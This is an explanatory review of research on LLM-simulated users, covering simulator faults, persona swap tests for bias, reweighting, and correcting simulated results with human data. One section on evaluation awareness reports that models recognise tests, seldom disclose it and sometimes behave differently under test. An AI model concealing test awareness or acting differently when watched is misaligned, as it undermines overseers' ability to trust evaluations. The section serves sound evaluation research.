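A bad simulator can be hard to recognise from its conversations, because a simulated user who sounds real may still approve work that doesn't function. In *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, four people compared sessions from real and simulated users and mistook the simulated one for the real one 46% of the time, close to chance.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested whether existing measures of simulator quality can detect such problems. They started from real sessions in which people worked with AI agents on products such as web apps and games. A model wrote a profile of each user, and a simulator replayed the session with a new agent, once normally and once with one of ten planted faults:

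- favouring one particular agent
- staying dissatisfied even when the work is good
- approving broken work
- stopping too early
- revealing all the requirements at the start
- pursuing a different goal
- dropping the user's requirements
- writing in a different style
- debugging the agent's work for it
- switching to another language

A test suite counted as detecting a fault if at least one of its measures gave reliably lower scores to the faulty replays. The suites from SWE-Together and an earlier project, SimulatorArena, each detected six of the ten faults, the VISTA suite detected five, and the behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none. All four missed favouritism towards one agent, a serious fault in a test meant to rank agents.

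Some faults can make a simulator look more realistic. The normal simulator sent more messages than real users did, so a fault that cut its sessions short brought their length closer to that of real users' sessions.

The researchers' own suite detected all ten faults. But they chose both the faults and the measures, and a suite with many measures has more chances to detect something. It is also easier to detect a fault across many replays than to decide which individual replays to discard. For faults in an individual user's goals, requirements or style, a threshold that let through 5% of the faulty replays kept only 10% of the sound ones.

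Their suite scores simulators at three levels. Ranking agreement measures whether simulated users rank agents in the same order as real users. Population fidelity covers overall behaviour, such as how often users report a bug. Individual fidelity measures whether each replay keeps the original user's goal, requirements and manner. The table shows the scores, out of 100, for six simulators on 351 real sessions. The first three used profiles written using the researchers' method.

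| Simulator | Ranking agreement | Population fidelity | Individual fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile with Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| Profile with GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| Profile with GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| SimulatorArena | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| τ²-bench | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 |

No simulator led on all three levels. SimulatorArena's simulator ranked the nine agents most accurately, though it was less faithful to users than the profile with Sonnet 5. It put 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the same order as real users' reactions did, a rank correlation of 0.67. The profile with Sonnet 5 matched that order for 26 pairs, a correlation of 0.44. The same language model classified both the real and the simulated users' reactions, so its errors could affect both rankings.

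One pair of replays shows how a ranking can go wrong. A user wanted a logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered image files, while the other delivered only prompts for making the images elsewhere. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

### What simulated users do well

These errors matter less when a developer compares two versions of the same system. If simulated users raise both versions' success rates by ten points, the difference between the versions is still correct. The developer can also repeat the same tasks after every change and get results within hours.

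The comparison fails when one version works better for simulated users and the other works better for real ones. Suppose version A succeeds with 80% of simulated users and 60% of real ones, while version B succeeds with 75% and 68%. Version A scores higher in the simulation, but more customers would succeed with B, perhaps because it handles real users' short, incomplete messages better.

Finding failures requires even less realism. If an agent refunds a ticket against the airline's rules, it has made an error however unusual the simulated customer was, and a developer can confirm the error by reading the conversation. Stress tests with evolved personas rely on this. A test that finds no failures is weaker evidence, because cooperative simulated customers may never create the situations in which the agent fails.

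A study of online shopping found that simulations can get the broad outcome right but the details wrong. For *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 40 people shop with Amazon's assistant Rufus, then had a simulated twin of each person repeat the tasks. The twins gave similar feedback on the assistant's design and matched people's decisions about whether to buy with an F1 score of 0.9, but only about 2% of the pairs chose the same product. The F1 score combines the share of predicted purchases that were right with the share of actual purchases that were predicted, and 1 is perfect. If 82% of people buy something, predicting a purchase every time also scores 0.9.

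### Following a profile is not the same as being realistic

Li, Hao and colleagues tested products on their MatrAIx personas in 18,189 trials on eight tasks, and ran another 400 trials to measure whether the personas behaved as their profiles said. For these 400, they took ten behavioural attributes and assigned one extreme of each to five personas and the opposite extreme to five others. They repeated this with surveys, chatbots, websites and apps. A language model judged that the personas adhered to their profiles in 366 of the 400 trials (91.5%), with the weakest adherence in apps.

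As with personality tests, a persona's high adherence to an assigned attribute doesn't show that real people with that attribute would behave the same way. If an "impatient" persona abandons a chatbot after one wrong answer, the trial counts as a success, even if most impatient people would try two more times.

Adherence in a controlled test also doesn't guarantee useful differences between personas in an ordinary one. In another MatrAIx study, about 1,000 personas played by GPT-5.5 asked the same assistant for a meal plan, then said how likely they were to follow it. The study tested whether any of 82 attributes was related to the answer. Personas of parents whose children had left home seemed more willing than those of people changing careers (66% versus 46%). But 82 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about four "significant" results by chance alone. After correction for this,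 no attribute had a significant effect, and the lowest corrected p-value was 0.51, far above the 0.05 threshold.

An effect did survive when the attribute was closely connected to the task. In a test involving OpenBB, an investment research platform, personas with different levels of trust gave different answers. Three models put the four trust groups in the same order, so the effect is less likely to be a quirk of one model. The models could still all be wrong in the same way about how trusting people behave, and Li, Hao and colleagues say human studies are still necessary before anyone applies such findings to real populations.

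### Can the tested model recognise a simulated user?

A test can also mislead if the AI system detects that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behaves differently from usual. A simulated customer who is too polite and well organised might reveal that the conversation is a test.

Models can often tell simulated conversations from real ones when asked. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) used Petri, a tool in which one model plays the user and the environment to see whether another model misbehaves. They then showed the tested model a Petri transcript and a real conversation and asked which was more realistic. Gemini 3.5 Flash chose the Petri transcript 14% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 10%, Claude Opus 4.8 2% and GPT-5.5 1%, compared with the 50% expected if the two kinds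 were indistinguishable.

To make the tests more realistic, the researchers had the simulator draft several versions of each step, and a copy of the tested model criticised the drafts and chose the most lifelike. The simulated transcripts then won between 6% and 26% of the comparisons, and the Claude and Gemini models voiced suspicion less often. Sonnet 4.6 also complied with harmful requests more often, while GPT-5.5 misbehaved less. But the realistic requests were subtler, so these changes don't necessarily mean that the models had stopped recognising the test. The transcripts also differed from real conversations in both their scenarios and their users, so researchers would have to keep the scenario fixed and swap only the user's messages to isolate the user's effect.

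*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) warns that asking a model whether it is being tested doesn't reveal whether it recognised the test while answering. A model's unprompted comments are also incomplete evidence. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, cites British government tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed any awareness of them in only 2.3% of interactions.

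It is less clear how much models change their behaviour when they suspect a test. *SayDo* (2026) tests models that control robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a test, compared with 39% of the others. The model may mention tests more often when a danger is obvious, so this difference doesn't show that suspicion made it safer. *SayDo* found no systematic influence of suspicion on behaviour, and in one episode the model suspected a simulation but carried out the dangerous step anyway.

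Even if a simulated user is perfectly realistic, other parts of the simulation can make a model suspicious. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a study of a Claude model and several others, found that most of the models, in a majority of their runs, considered whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated.

Models seem less likely to identify a test as a test when it more closely resembles ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared simulated deployments of GPT-5.2 with traditional handcrafted tests. On three measures of evaluation awareness, the rates in the simulated deployments were at most 2.6 times those in real use, much closer than the rates in the handcrafted tests. The rate in real use isn't zero, partly because some real users are informally testing the model.

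## Can changing only the persona reveal bias in a model?

Yes, because neither persona has to resemble a real person for the comparison to work. If a chatbot recommends a lower salary to a woman than to a man with the same job and experience, that difference reveals a bias in the chatbot. But the size of the gap, and sometimes its direction, depends on how the persona is presented to the model.

### How the swap test works

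Researchers keep a request fixed, change one attribute of the person making it, and compare the model's answers. Social scientists have long tested employers in a similar way, with job applications that differ only in one detail, such as the applicant's name.

Suppose a researcher has 200 questions about whether to see a doctor for a symptom. The model receives each question twice, once with the line "The user is a woman" and once with "The user is a man".

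| | Advises the man to go | Advises the man not to go |
|---|---|---|
| Advises the woman to go | 120 | 24 |
| Advises the woman not to go | 10 | 46 |

The model sends the woman to a doctor for 144 questions (72%) and the man for 130 (65%), a gap of 7 percentage points. With *b* = 24, *c* = 10 and *n* = 200, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

(*b* − *c*)/*n* ± 1.96 · √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

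which runs from 1.4 to 12.6 points and so excludes zero. If the researcher had used one set of 200 questions for women and a different set for men, the same percentages would give an interval from −2.1 to 16.1. Pairing removes the variation between questions, so a smaller test can detect the gap.

Some of the 34 disagreements may be due to chance, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Chance disagreements should go in each direction about equally often, so they widen the interval without creating a gap.

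The swap test needs realistic requests, since a difference between personas on questions that nobody asks is of little interest. Unlike a poll of personas, it doesn't need the right mix of people or a realistic answer from each one, because the model isn't simulating anybody.

The persona must also describe the user, as in "The user is a Black woman", because "You are a Black woman" tests how the model plays her rather than how it treats her. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate lines of research. If a model answers differently when it plays two different roles, that isn't necessarily a fault, because real groups differ in their opinions.

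### Loans, job offers and first names

An early large test looked at decisions about other people. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, used a model to write 70 yes-or-no questions, such as whether to approve a loan or make a job offer. Nine ages, three genders and five races produced 9,450 versions. The researchers compared the log-odds of a "yes" for each group with those for a 60-year-old white man:

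score = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) − ln(*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀))

Here *p* is the probability of a "yes" for the group and *p*₀ is the probability for the white man. If *p*₀ is 50%, a score of 1 means that *p* is 73%.

Anthropic's Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and it disfavoured people over 60. The racial and non-binary effects were smaller when a name such as Jalen Washington replaced the stated race and gender, and the preference for Black people was no longer statistically significant. Telling the model that the law forbids considering such characteristics reduced the average score to about 0.15, while the decisions stayed close to the original ones, with a correlation of about 0.92.

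Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, tested fairness towards the user. They compared ChatGPT's responses to the same requests when only the user's name changed, and GPT-4o judged whether the differences reflected a harmful stereotype. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), they did in about 0.1% of cases overall and up to about 1% in some domains with older models. The quality of the answers didn't differ by name.

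A rate of 0.1% still means about a thousand cases per million requests. The figure also depends on GPT-4o's judgement, which matched human raters more than 90% of the time on gender but less often on race. Not every difference is harmful. Users with female-sounding names more often got stories with a female protagonist, which some of them may prefer.

### Wrong answers, refusals and flattery

Longer descriptions of the user have produced larger effects. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put short biographies before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. All three models tested gave fewer truthful answers on the misconceptions when the user had little education or wasn't a native English speaker. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer almost 11% of the questions from users with both traits,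 compared with 3.61% without a biography, and some refusals mocked the user's English.

Language models wrote most of the biographies, and the researchers acknowledge that these may be caricatures that exaggerate the results. A swap test can still work with an unrealistic persona, but a model may not react to ordinary users the way it reacts to a caricature.

Refusals may also depend less on personas in newer models. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on three classification tasks, with nine wordings of the prompt. Personas affected refusals less in more capable models. The choice of model and task significantly influenced refusals, and the researchers conclude that earlier work overestimated the effect of personas.

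User profiles can also make a model too agreeable. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages designed to get a model to agree with a particular synthetic user when it should correct or challenge them. Across 14 models, placing that user's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Earlier conversations with a different persona also raised it, while long impersonal text lowered it slightly, so part of the effect seems to come from having any personal context at all. The comparison does not show which groups of users are most affected.

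### Stating an identity and revealing it

Few people tell a chatbot their race and gender, so a model usually has only indirect cues, such as a name, a dialect or an earlier conversation. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared these cues using 14.8 million prompts about health, salaries and the law. They also asked each model to guess the user's race. The table shows how often two of the models identified Black users as Black.

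| Cue | Example | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated identity | A note that the user is a Black man | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Name | A note that the user is called Tyrone | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Dialect | "I done had unexplained weight loss" | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| Earlier conversation | A real user's chat about converting a car to electric | Under 2% | Under 2% |

The researchers then compared the answers for Black and white users in nine combinations of model and task. In eight of them, at least one cue favoured Black users while another favoured white users, and the difference was too large to be chance. The same was true of gender. A test with a single cue disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of bias 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% of the time for gender. The majority isn't necessarily right, but a company that tested only names could reach the opposite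 conclusion from one that tested only dialect.

A cue also conveys more than one attribute. A name can suggest social class as well as race, and a dialect can suggest region and informality. OLMo 2, the third model, never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect changed its answers more than those of the other models, so it was evidently reacting to the wording itself. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues that real users provide, checking what else each cue conveys, and reporting the results separately.

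Tests that state a user's identity may exaggerate how much models differentiate between users in practice. Weeber and colleagues tested seven models on advice, fact-checking, moral judgements and political writing, looking for differences by gender, race and age across 24 combinations of task and attribute. When users stated the attribute in their own message, the answers differed significantly in 20 of the 24. They differed in nine when the cue was real people's earlier chats, and in only one when it was a name in the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model).

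One explanation is that a model treats a stated attribute as relevant because the user mentioned it. Older users got salary recommendations up to $5,000 higher than younger users, but only when the prompt stated their age. The stated identities also poorly predicted the effects of real chats. In seven of the nine combinations where real chats made a difference, no other cue produced exactly the same pattern of differences.

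Comparing stated and implied identity requires care because removing the statement of identity also changes the prompt. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked models to complete sentences from Wikipedia. Google's Gemma 3 refused 7.5 percentage points more often when a user introduced himself as Black than when he introduced himself as white. When dialect replaced the introduction, the gap was only 0.6 points. Haq and Saldías conclude that safety training is sensitive to explicit labels but not to dialect.

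The paper's own breakdown suggests that leaving out the user's introduction accounts for most of the drop. Of the 1,743 responses counted as refusals, only 38 were explicit, and the rest were evasions such as asking for the full prompt. There were 630 evasions for the user who said he was Black, 116 for the one writing in African American Vernacular English, and 95 for a request in standard English with no introduction. The dialect was also represented by a single artificial instruction, which is weak evidence of the difficulties that real speakers of the dialect had with customer-service agents.

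A model can infer an identity that contradicts the stated one. In an example from *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), a man discusses clothing design and Gemma 2 infers he is a woman.

### Real conversations and small gaps

Real conversations avoid artificial cues, but they differ in more than the user's identity. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) asked models questions about medicine, law, benefits, politics and pay after each of 8,011 real conversations. The answers should not have depended on who was asking. Yet in some areas, two models responded significantly differently to Black and white users, or to women and men, on more than half of the questions.

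A statistically significant difference can still be tiny. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) repeated much of the experiment with three other models and measured the size of the gaps. Where salary recommendations differed significantly, the average gap between the groups furthest apart was $360. On the yes-or-no questions, at most 2.5 answers out of 50 differed between groups.

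The two results are compatible. Kearney and colleagues compared the probability of a "yes", which can shift slightly without changing the answer a user sees. They used thousands of conversations, so even a slight shift could be statistically significant. For medicine and law, they also chose the questions each model was least certain about, where answers are easiest to change.

The topic of the earlier conversation affected Gemma's salary recommendations more than the user's group did. The recommendations for two users differed by an average of $1,494 if they belonged to the same group and had discussed the same topic, $1,508 if they belonged to different groups, and $1,678 if they belonged to the same group but had discussed different topics. Talking about luxury travel raised the recommended salary, and talking about a job search lowered it.

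A model can still treat groups unequally because they talk about different things. Younger users discussed job searches more often, which helps explain their slightly lower salary recommendations. A swap test that changes only a stated age would miss this difference, because it keeps the rest of the conversation the same.

### When the right answer changes

The doctor example can reveal bias only if the symptom calls for the same advice for both users. Weeber and colleagues point out that extreme tiredness and nausea can be signs of a heart attack in women, so a model that answers men and women differently may be right. Kearney and colleagues had a doctor check that the correct advice for each symptom didn't depend on the user's demographics.

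In some areas, a good answer depends on the user's circumstances. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer for Whom?*, paired each of 97 questions from an eating-disorder forum with 16 user biographies that varied race, gender and body mass index. Three models from 2026 answered each question with every biography and with none. Explicit signs of an eating disorder, such as a mention of relapse, raised the answers' safety scores by 10 to 14 points. This is desirable because diet advice that suits most people can harm someone who is ill.

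Body size produced the largest gap between users. The test scored how safe each answer was for the user, rather than whether the answers matched. This matters because weight is medically relevant, so different answers alone wouldn't prove bias. Wang and colleagues say the results fit the stereotype that eating disorders mainly affect thin white women, which could leave other users with less protection. Claude graded the answers, so the result also depends on its judgement of what is safe.

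Even a well-designed swap test doesn't show how many real users a bias affects. Suppose the 7-point gap in the doctor example appears only when users state their gender, and women do so in 2% of their questions. The bias then adds about 1.4 referrals per 1,000 questions from women. If the model also reacts to the name on the account, the number could be far higher, even though the invented users in the test are the same.

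### Harmful comments for testing detectors

Developers who want varied test material can worry less about how common each persona is. In *Beyond Static Benchmarks*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) used personas to write harmful comments for testing software meant to detect them. Each persona combined a profile, such as a 27-year-old graphic designer from Toronto who plays role-playing games, with a strategy for provoking people. A language model then replied to a real Reddit thread in that role. Three models wrote 3,000 comments each.

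Four detectors caught an average of 13.5% of the comments based on trolling strategies, compared with 24.2% and 28.7% in two existing collections of trolling. For comments based on categories of abuse, they caught 31.1%, compared with 63.2% in the hardest of six existing collections. Personas also made the comments more varied. Llama 3.1 70B used 6,776 different words with personas and 4,044 without them.

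A low detection rate could mean that the comments were barely harmful. To check, the researchers had five people judge 100 comments, half of them trolling and half deliberately helpful, and the majority verdict was correct for 96%. This suggests that the trolling was recognizable, although it is easier to distinguish from deliberate helpfulness than from ordinary rudeness. Developers can examine the specific comments their detectors missed, but the 13.5% detection rate isn't an estimate of how much real trolling the detectors catch, because the researchers paired profiles and strategies at random.

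## How can results from generated populations be checked and corrected?

Weighting can correct a generated population with the wrong mix of people, and data from a small sample of real people can correct wrong answers. Both need a defined target population, which many studies lack. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 peer-reviewed studies that used personas. Only 22 (35%) discussed whether the personas were representative, and 27 targeted an undifferentiated "general population". In 38 studies, the interactions were artificial, for example because the prompt stated a user's politics outright. Some of the studies only tested whether a chatbot stays in character, which doesn't require representative personas, so the 35% figure somewhat overstates the problem.

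Batzner and colleagues turned their review into a checklist for future studies.

| Part | What a study should report |
|---|---|
| Application | The task, the capability tested, the domain and concrete uses |
| Population | The target population, the demographic attributes and the format of the personas |
| Data source | Whether the data are new or reused, any existing datasets, and the method of making the personas |
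| Ecological validity | Whether the personas match the relevant users, the evidence behind them, and whether the experiment resembles real use |
| Reproducibility | The code, the full set of personas and enough documentation to repeat the study |
| Baselines | Comparisons with other persona datasets, with performance baselines and between social groups |
| Transparency | Funding, ethics, the authors' regional knowledge, how their backgrounds may have influenced the design, and limitations |

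A study could report all of this and still get wrong answers, but other researchers would find the errors more easily.

### Reweighting the personas

The simplest correction gives each persona the weight

*w* = share of its group in the real population / share of its group in the generated population

In the earlier election example, half the voters live in cities, but 80% of the personas do. City personas get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and rural ones 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. With these weights, the Greens' estimated share of the vote falls from 64% to the correct 55%.

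This works because those personas vote like their real counterparts. In the second version of the example, the simulation also understated Green support in both places, and the errors happened to cancel. Reweighting that poll would move its result from the correct 55% to 47.5%.

Reweighting becomes unreliable when a group is almost missing from the generated population. When Amidei and colleagues had GPT-4o write 826 personas, about one was conservative. Suppose that 35% of the real population is conservative. That persona then gets a weight of about 0.35/(1/826) = 289, and each of the others gets about 0.65. If the one conservative persona supports a new dam, the weighted poll will show at least 35% support, however the other 825 answer.

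The effective sample size measures how much precision the weights cost. It is the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision, and survey researchers usually approximate it as

*n*_eff = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

The effective sample size of the 826 personas is 826² / 83,930, or about 8. The margin of error on a result near 50% grows from 3 percentage points to 34. In the election example, 1,000 personas would still have an effective sample size of 640.

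GPT-4o generates conservatives so rarely that getting 100 would take more than 80,000 personas. Specifying 100 conservatives in the profiles and giving each a modest weight requires far fewer personas.

Developers often know only the totals for each attribute, such as age or region. Raking, also called iterative proportional fitting, adjusts the personas' weights to match these totals. *SemaPop* (2026) starts with equal weights, adjusts them to match the first attribute's totals, then the second's, and repeats the cycle because each adjustment disturbs the others. Raking can't repair unrealistic combinations if the totals are already right, so it would change nothing in the invented town where every teenager was rich.

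Reweighting also can't add answers that no persona gave. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026), researchers reweighted generated respondents to match the published results of 63 studies. Often, none of the generated respondents gave extreme answers, so reweighting alone couldn't reproduce the spread of human answers, and the researchers had to change some of the generated answers too. The adjusted respondents match the published results by design, so the match isn't evidence that they are realistic.

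### Selecting personas by their answers

Developers can also select personas by how they answer questions. In *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) built more than 160,000 personas from blogs, tweets and Reddit posts. They gave each persona a Big Five personality test and compared the results with those of a million people.

The selection has two steps. The first estimates the ratio of how common each persona's pattern of answers is among people to how common it is among the personas, and keeps the 70% of personas with the highest ratios. The second matches the remaining personas' answers to people's using optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another with the least total change. It then draws 5,000 personas at random, favouring those whose answers need to change least.

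The table shows the average of four measures of distance from human answers, where lower is better.

| Personas | Test used for selection | Three other questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Best existing collection | 0.383 | 0.337 |
| Hu and colleagues' full pool | 0.264 | 0.239 |
| Selected personas | 0.186 | 0.226 |

Selection reduced the distance by 29% on the test it used, but by only about 5% on the other questionnaires. Most of the advantage over existing collections on those questionnaires came from the pool itself. Personas aligned on personality may therefore not match people on other things, such as shopping.

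One way to correct results is to adjust the generated answers. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that personas based on values still gave much less varied answers than people did. A calibration that widens the spread of the answers without changing their average brought them much closer to people's answers.

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) adjusts answers to match published survey totals, including totals for each party. It also describes a problem with correcting opinions that are too strongly correlated. Random answers weaken correlations too, so a more realistic correlation may only mean that the personas' answers have become more random.

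### Correcting the result with a few real people

None of these adjustments shows how real people would behave in a new situation. Prediction-powered inference combines a large simulated sample with a small human one to find out. It needs matched cases, in which a person and a simulated user attempt the same task. The estimate is

simulated average + average of (human result − simulated result) on the matched cases

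Suppose simulated customers complete 10,000 sessions with an airline's AI agent, and the agent succeeds in 72% of them. The company then picks 300 of these sessions at random and has real customers attempt the same tasks. The agent succeeds in 61% of the sessions with real customers and 70% of the 300 matching simulated sessions. The corrected success rate is 72 + (61 − 70) = 63%.

The simulator was 9 points too optimistic on the 300 matched tasks, so the company subtracts 9 points from the overall simulated result. The corrected estimate is 63%, which is 2 points higher than the 61% for real customers on the matched tasks. Those tasks seem slightly harder than average, since the simulated customers also did 2 points worse on them than they did overall.

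The correction works on average even if the simulator is badly biased, provided the matched cases represent the full set of cases and the participants represent the real customers. If all 300 participants spoke Standard American English, for example, the estimate would not reflect the lower success rate that Seshadri and colleagues found among speakers of African American Vernacular English.

### When a simulator saves nothing

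With *N* simulated sessions and *n* matched cases, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

Var(*f*)/*N* + Var(*Y* − *f*)/*n*

where *Y* is the human result and *f* is the simulated one. Using the human sessions alone would give a variance of Var(*Y*)/*n*. Simulated sessions are cheap, so the first term can be made tiny. The simulator therefore saves human data only if the differences *Y* − *f* vary less than the human results do.

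In the airline example, this depends on how often the person and the simulated customer get different outcomes on the same task. All three simulators in the table have the same success rates, 72% overall and 70% on the matched cases.

| Matched cases with different outcomes | 95% margin of error | Worth in human sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 45 of 300 | ±4.4 points | 482 |
| 72 of 300 | ±5.5 points | 300 |
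| 137 of 300 | ±7.6 points | 157 |

The first simulator makes 300 human sessions as informative as 482, while the second adds no information. The third simulator's outcomes are unrelated to people's, so including them adds noise and makes the estimate worse than one based on the human sessions alone.

A simulator can have the right overall success rate and still be useless for identifying which sessions fail. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) therefore tests separately whether a simulator matches the overall rate and whether the same sessions fail.

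A refinement multiplies every simulated result in the formula by a number λ between 0 and 1, using the matched cases to choose the λ that minimises the variance. Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the simulator. If the simulator is useless, λ should be near 0, so the company gains nothing from using it but loses little.

### How many interviews have language models saved?

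The measured savings are mostly small. They depend on *R*², the share of the variation in people's answers that the simulator predicts. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, show that *n* respondents are then worth about

*n* / (1 − *R*²)

respondents. If *R*² is 0.1, a survey of 1,000 people is worth 1,111. For the digital twins, *R*² was only about 0.04, so the gain would be about 4%.

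Wei and Zhu tested the method on 83 questions from two American surveys, with census-style data on more than three million people per survey. Ordinary statistical models trained on earlier years of the surveys improved estimates of averages as much as adding 12.2% more respondents would for health questions, and 7.5% more for opinion questions. The best language models improved them only as much as adding 2.6% and 2.8% more. Language models have an advantage on new questions, for which no past answers exist. GPT-5-mini predicted how people rate their own health about as well as a statistical model trained on roughly 1,000 answers.

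Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tried four ways of simulating respondents on three survey questions. Without correction, the estimates were off by an average of 35–86%. Correction with 100 real answers and a tuned λ reduced this to 3–5%. But 100 randomly chosen people would give an unbiased estimate without any simulation, so a better test is how much the simulation adds to their answers. With λ fixed at 1, the 100 answers and the simulation together were only as informative as 57 to 68 real answers on average. With a tuned λ, the best method added the equivalent of 14 real answers on a question about calorie intake, and no method added more than about six on the other two questions.

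A company may save more by using simulations to decide how many people to ask each question. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, found that the best λ, the weight given to simulated answers, was zero for 26 of 68 questions in one survey and 40 of 133 in another. Correction alone reduced the squared error by 3.6% in the first survey and 1.5% in the second. Moving interviews towards questions the language model predicted poorly raised the reductions to 11.4% and 10.5%. If every interview costs the same, a question with four times as much variance left after correction should get twice as many respondents. Ye and Yoganarasimhan predicted this variance from the wording of the questions, using data from past surveys.

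Gains can be larger in experiments. In a case study in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026), the best setting improved precision about as much as enlarging the trial by nearly 50% would have.

*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* measures how well simulators predict overall percentages. On 961 questions from older surveys, the best of 16 language models was as accurate as a random sample of 23 people. With the right weights, an average of its predictions and a poll of 100 people would be about as accurate as a poll of 123. For a poll of 1,000, the extra 23 would hardly matter. This averaging doesn't remove the model's bias, and the worst tenth of the questions caused half of its squared error.

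Adding real answers to the prompt improved accuracy much more than adding models. Without any real results, the best model estimated new weekly polls as accurately as a survey of 31 people would. When the prompt included results for half the survey's questions, it matched a survey of about 51. For subgroups such as younger voters, it matched a survey of 27 group members without real results, and 163 when the prompt included the whole population's answer to the same question. The subgroup results come mainly from one American pollster, so they may not apply elsewhere.

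### Several simulators and unpublished answers

Repeating a study with several simulator models can reveal that a result depends on one of them. But agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, all 16 models combined were only as informative as 25 people, because they shared most of their errors. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93% of the time.

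Disagreement between models is more informative, especially about differences between groups. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six models simulate answers to 60 questions in 12 countries and counted an average estimate as invalid if it was off by more than 10 points. When an invalid estimate was compared with a valid one, the models disagreed more about the invalid one 87% of the time for differences between two countries, but only 71% of the time for the percentage in a single country.

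Shared errors help explain the gap. About 58% of the error variance was common to all six models, and about two-thirds of this shared part was the same in every country. If all six models overstate support for a policy by 15 points in both France and Japan, they can agree on the wrong percentage for each country and still get the difference between the countries right.

Zerhoudi also tested what would happen if researchers had people check the 20% of comparisons with the most disagreement. Among the remaining comparisons that the data could settle, 55% were still invalid, down from 64%. Researchers can therefore use disagreement to decide what to check first, but they can't assume the remaining comparisons are valid.

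Comparisons with human data can also mislead if the model saw that data in training, a problem known as contamination. The best model in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* was worth 345 people on the General Social Survey, but only 13 to 79 on six other survey programmes, which suggests that it had memorised some results.

In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), researchers built 1,271 simulated respondents from a 2025 survey and recorded their answers to new questions before any results of the 2026 survey were available, so those results could not have influenced the answers. They then compared the simulated answers with those of 1,161 people, checking the averages, the spread and the links with demographics. A company can do the same with its own unpublished customer data, as long as it fixes the prompts before looking at the human results.

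### Which checks does each claim need?

In their paper on MatrAIx, Li and colleagues write that validation must "match the intended use". The table applies this to four common claims.

| Claim | Human evidence | Other checks |
|---|---|---|
| The system can fail in this way | None, if the transcript proves the failure | Read the transcript and run the case again |
| System A works better than system B | A smaller test of both systems with real users | Use the same tasks for both and repeat with several simulator models |
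| Two groups get different results | Matched cases from both groups | Check each group's effective sample size, try several prompts and allow for the number of comparisons |
| A certain share of users will succeed or agree | Matched cases from a random sample of the target population | Weight the personas, report a margin of error and test on unpublished data |

A simulator's ranking of two systems is reliable only if it errs by about the same amount on both. Realistic conversations don't establish this, and measures of simulator quality can miss faults. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, two existing sets of measures rarely or never detected simulated users who stopped too early. Testing both systems with people can show whether the simulator favours one, and the results can be used to correct its estimate of the difference between them.

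A single correction for the whole population can make results worse for some groups, so comparisons between groups need matched cases from each group. When Krsteski and colleagues applied such a correction to estimates of calorie intake, the error fell in six of the seven groups they checked but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women.

To estimate the airline agent's success rate to within 5 points, the company would need about 366 real customers without a simulator. With the best simulator in the example, it would still need about 225.
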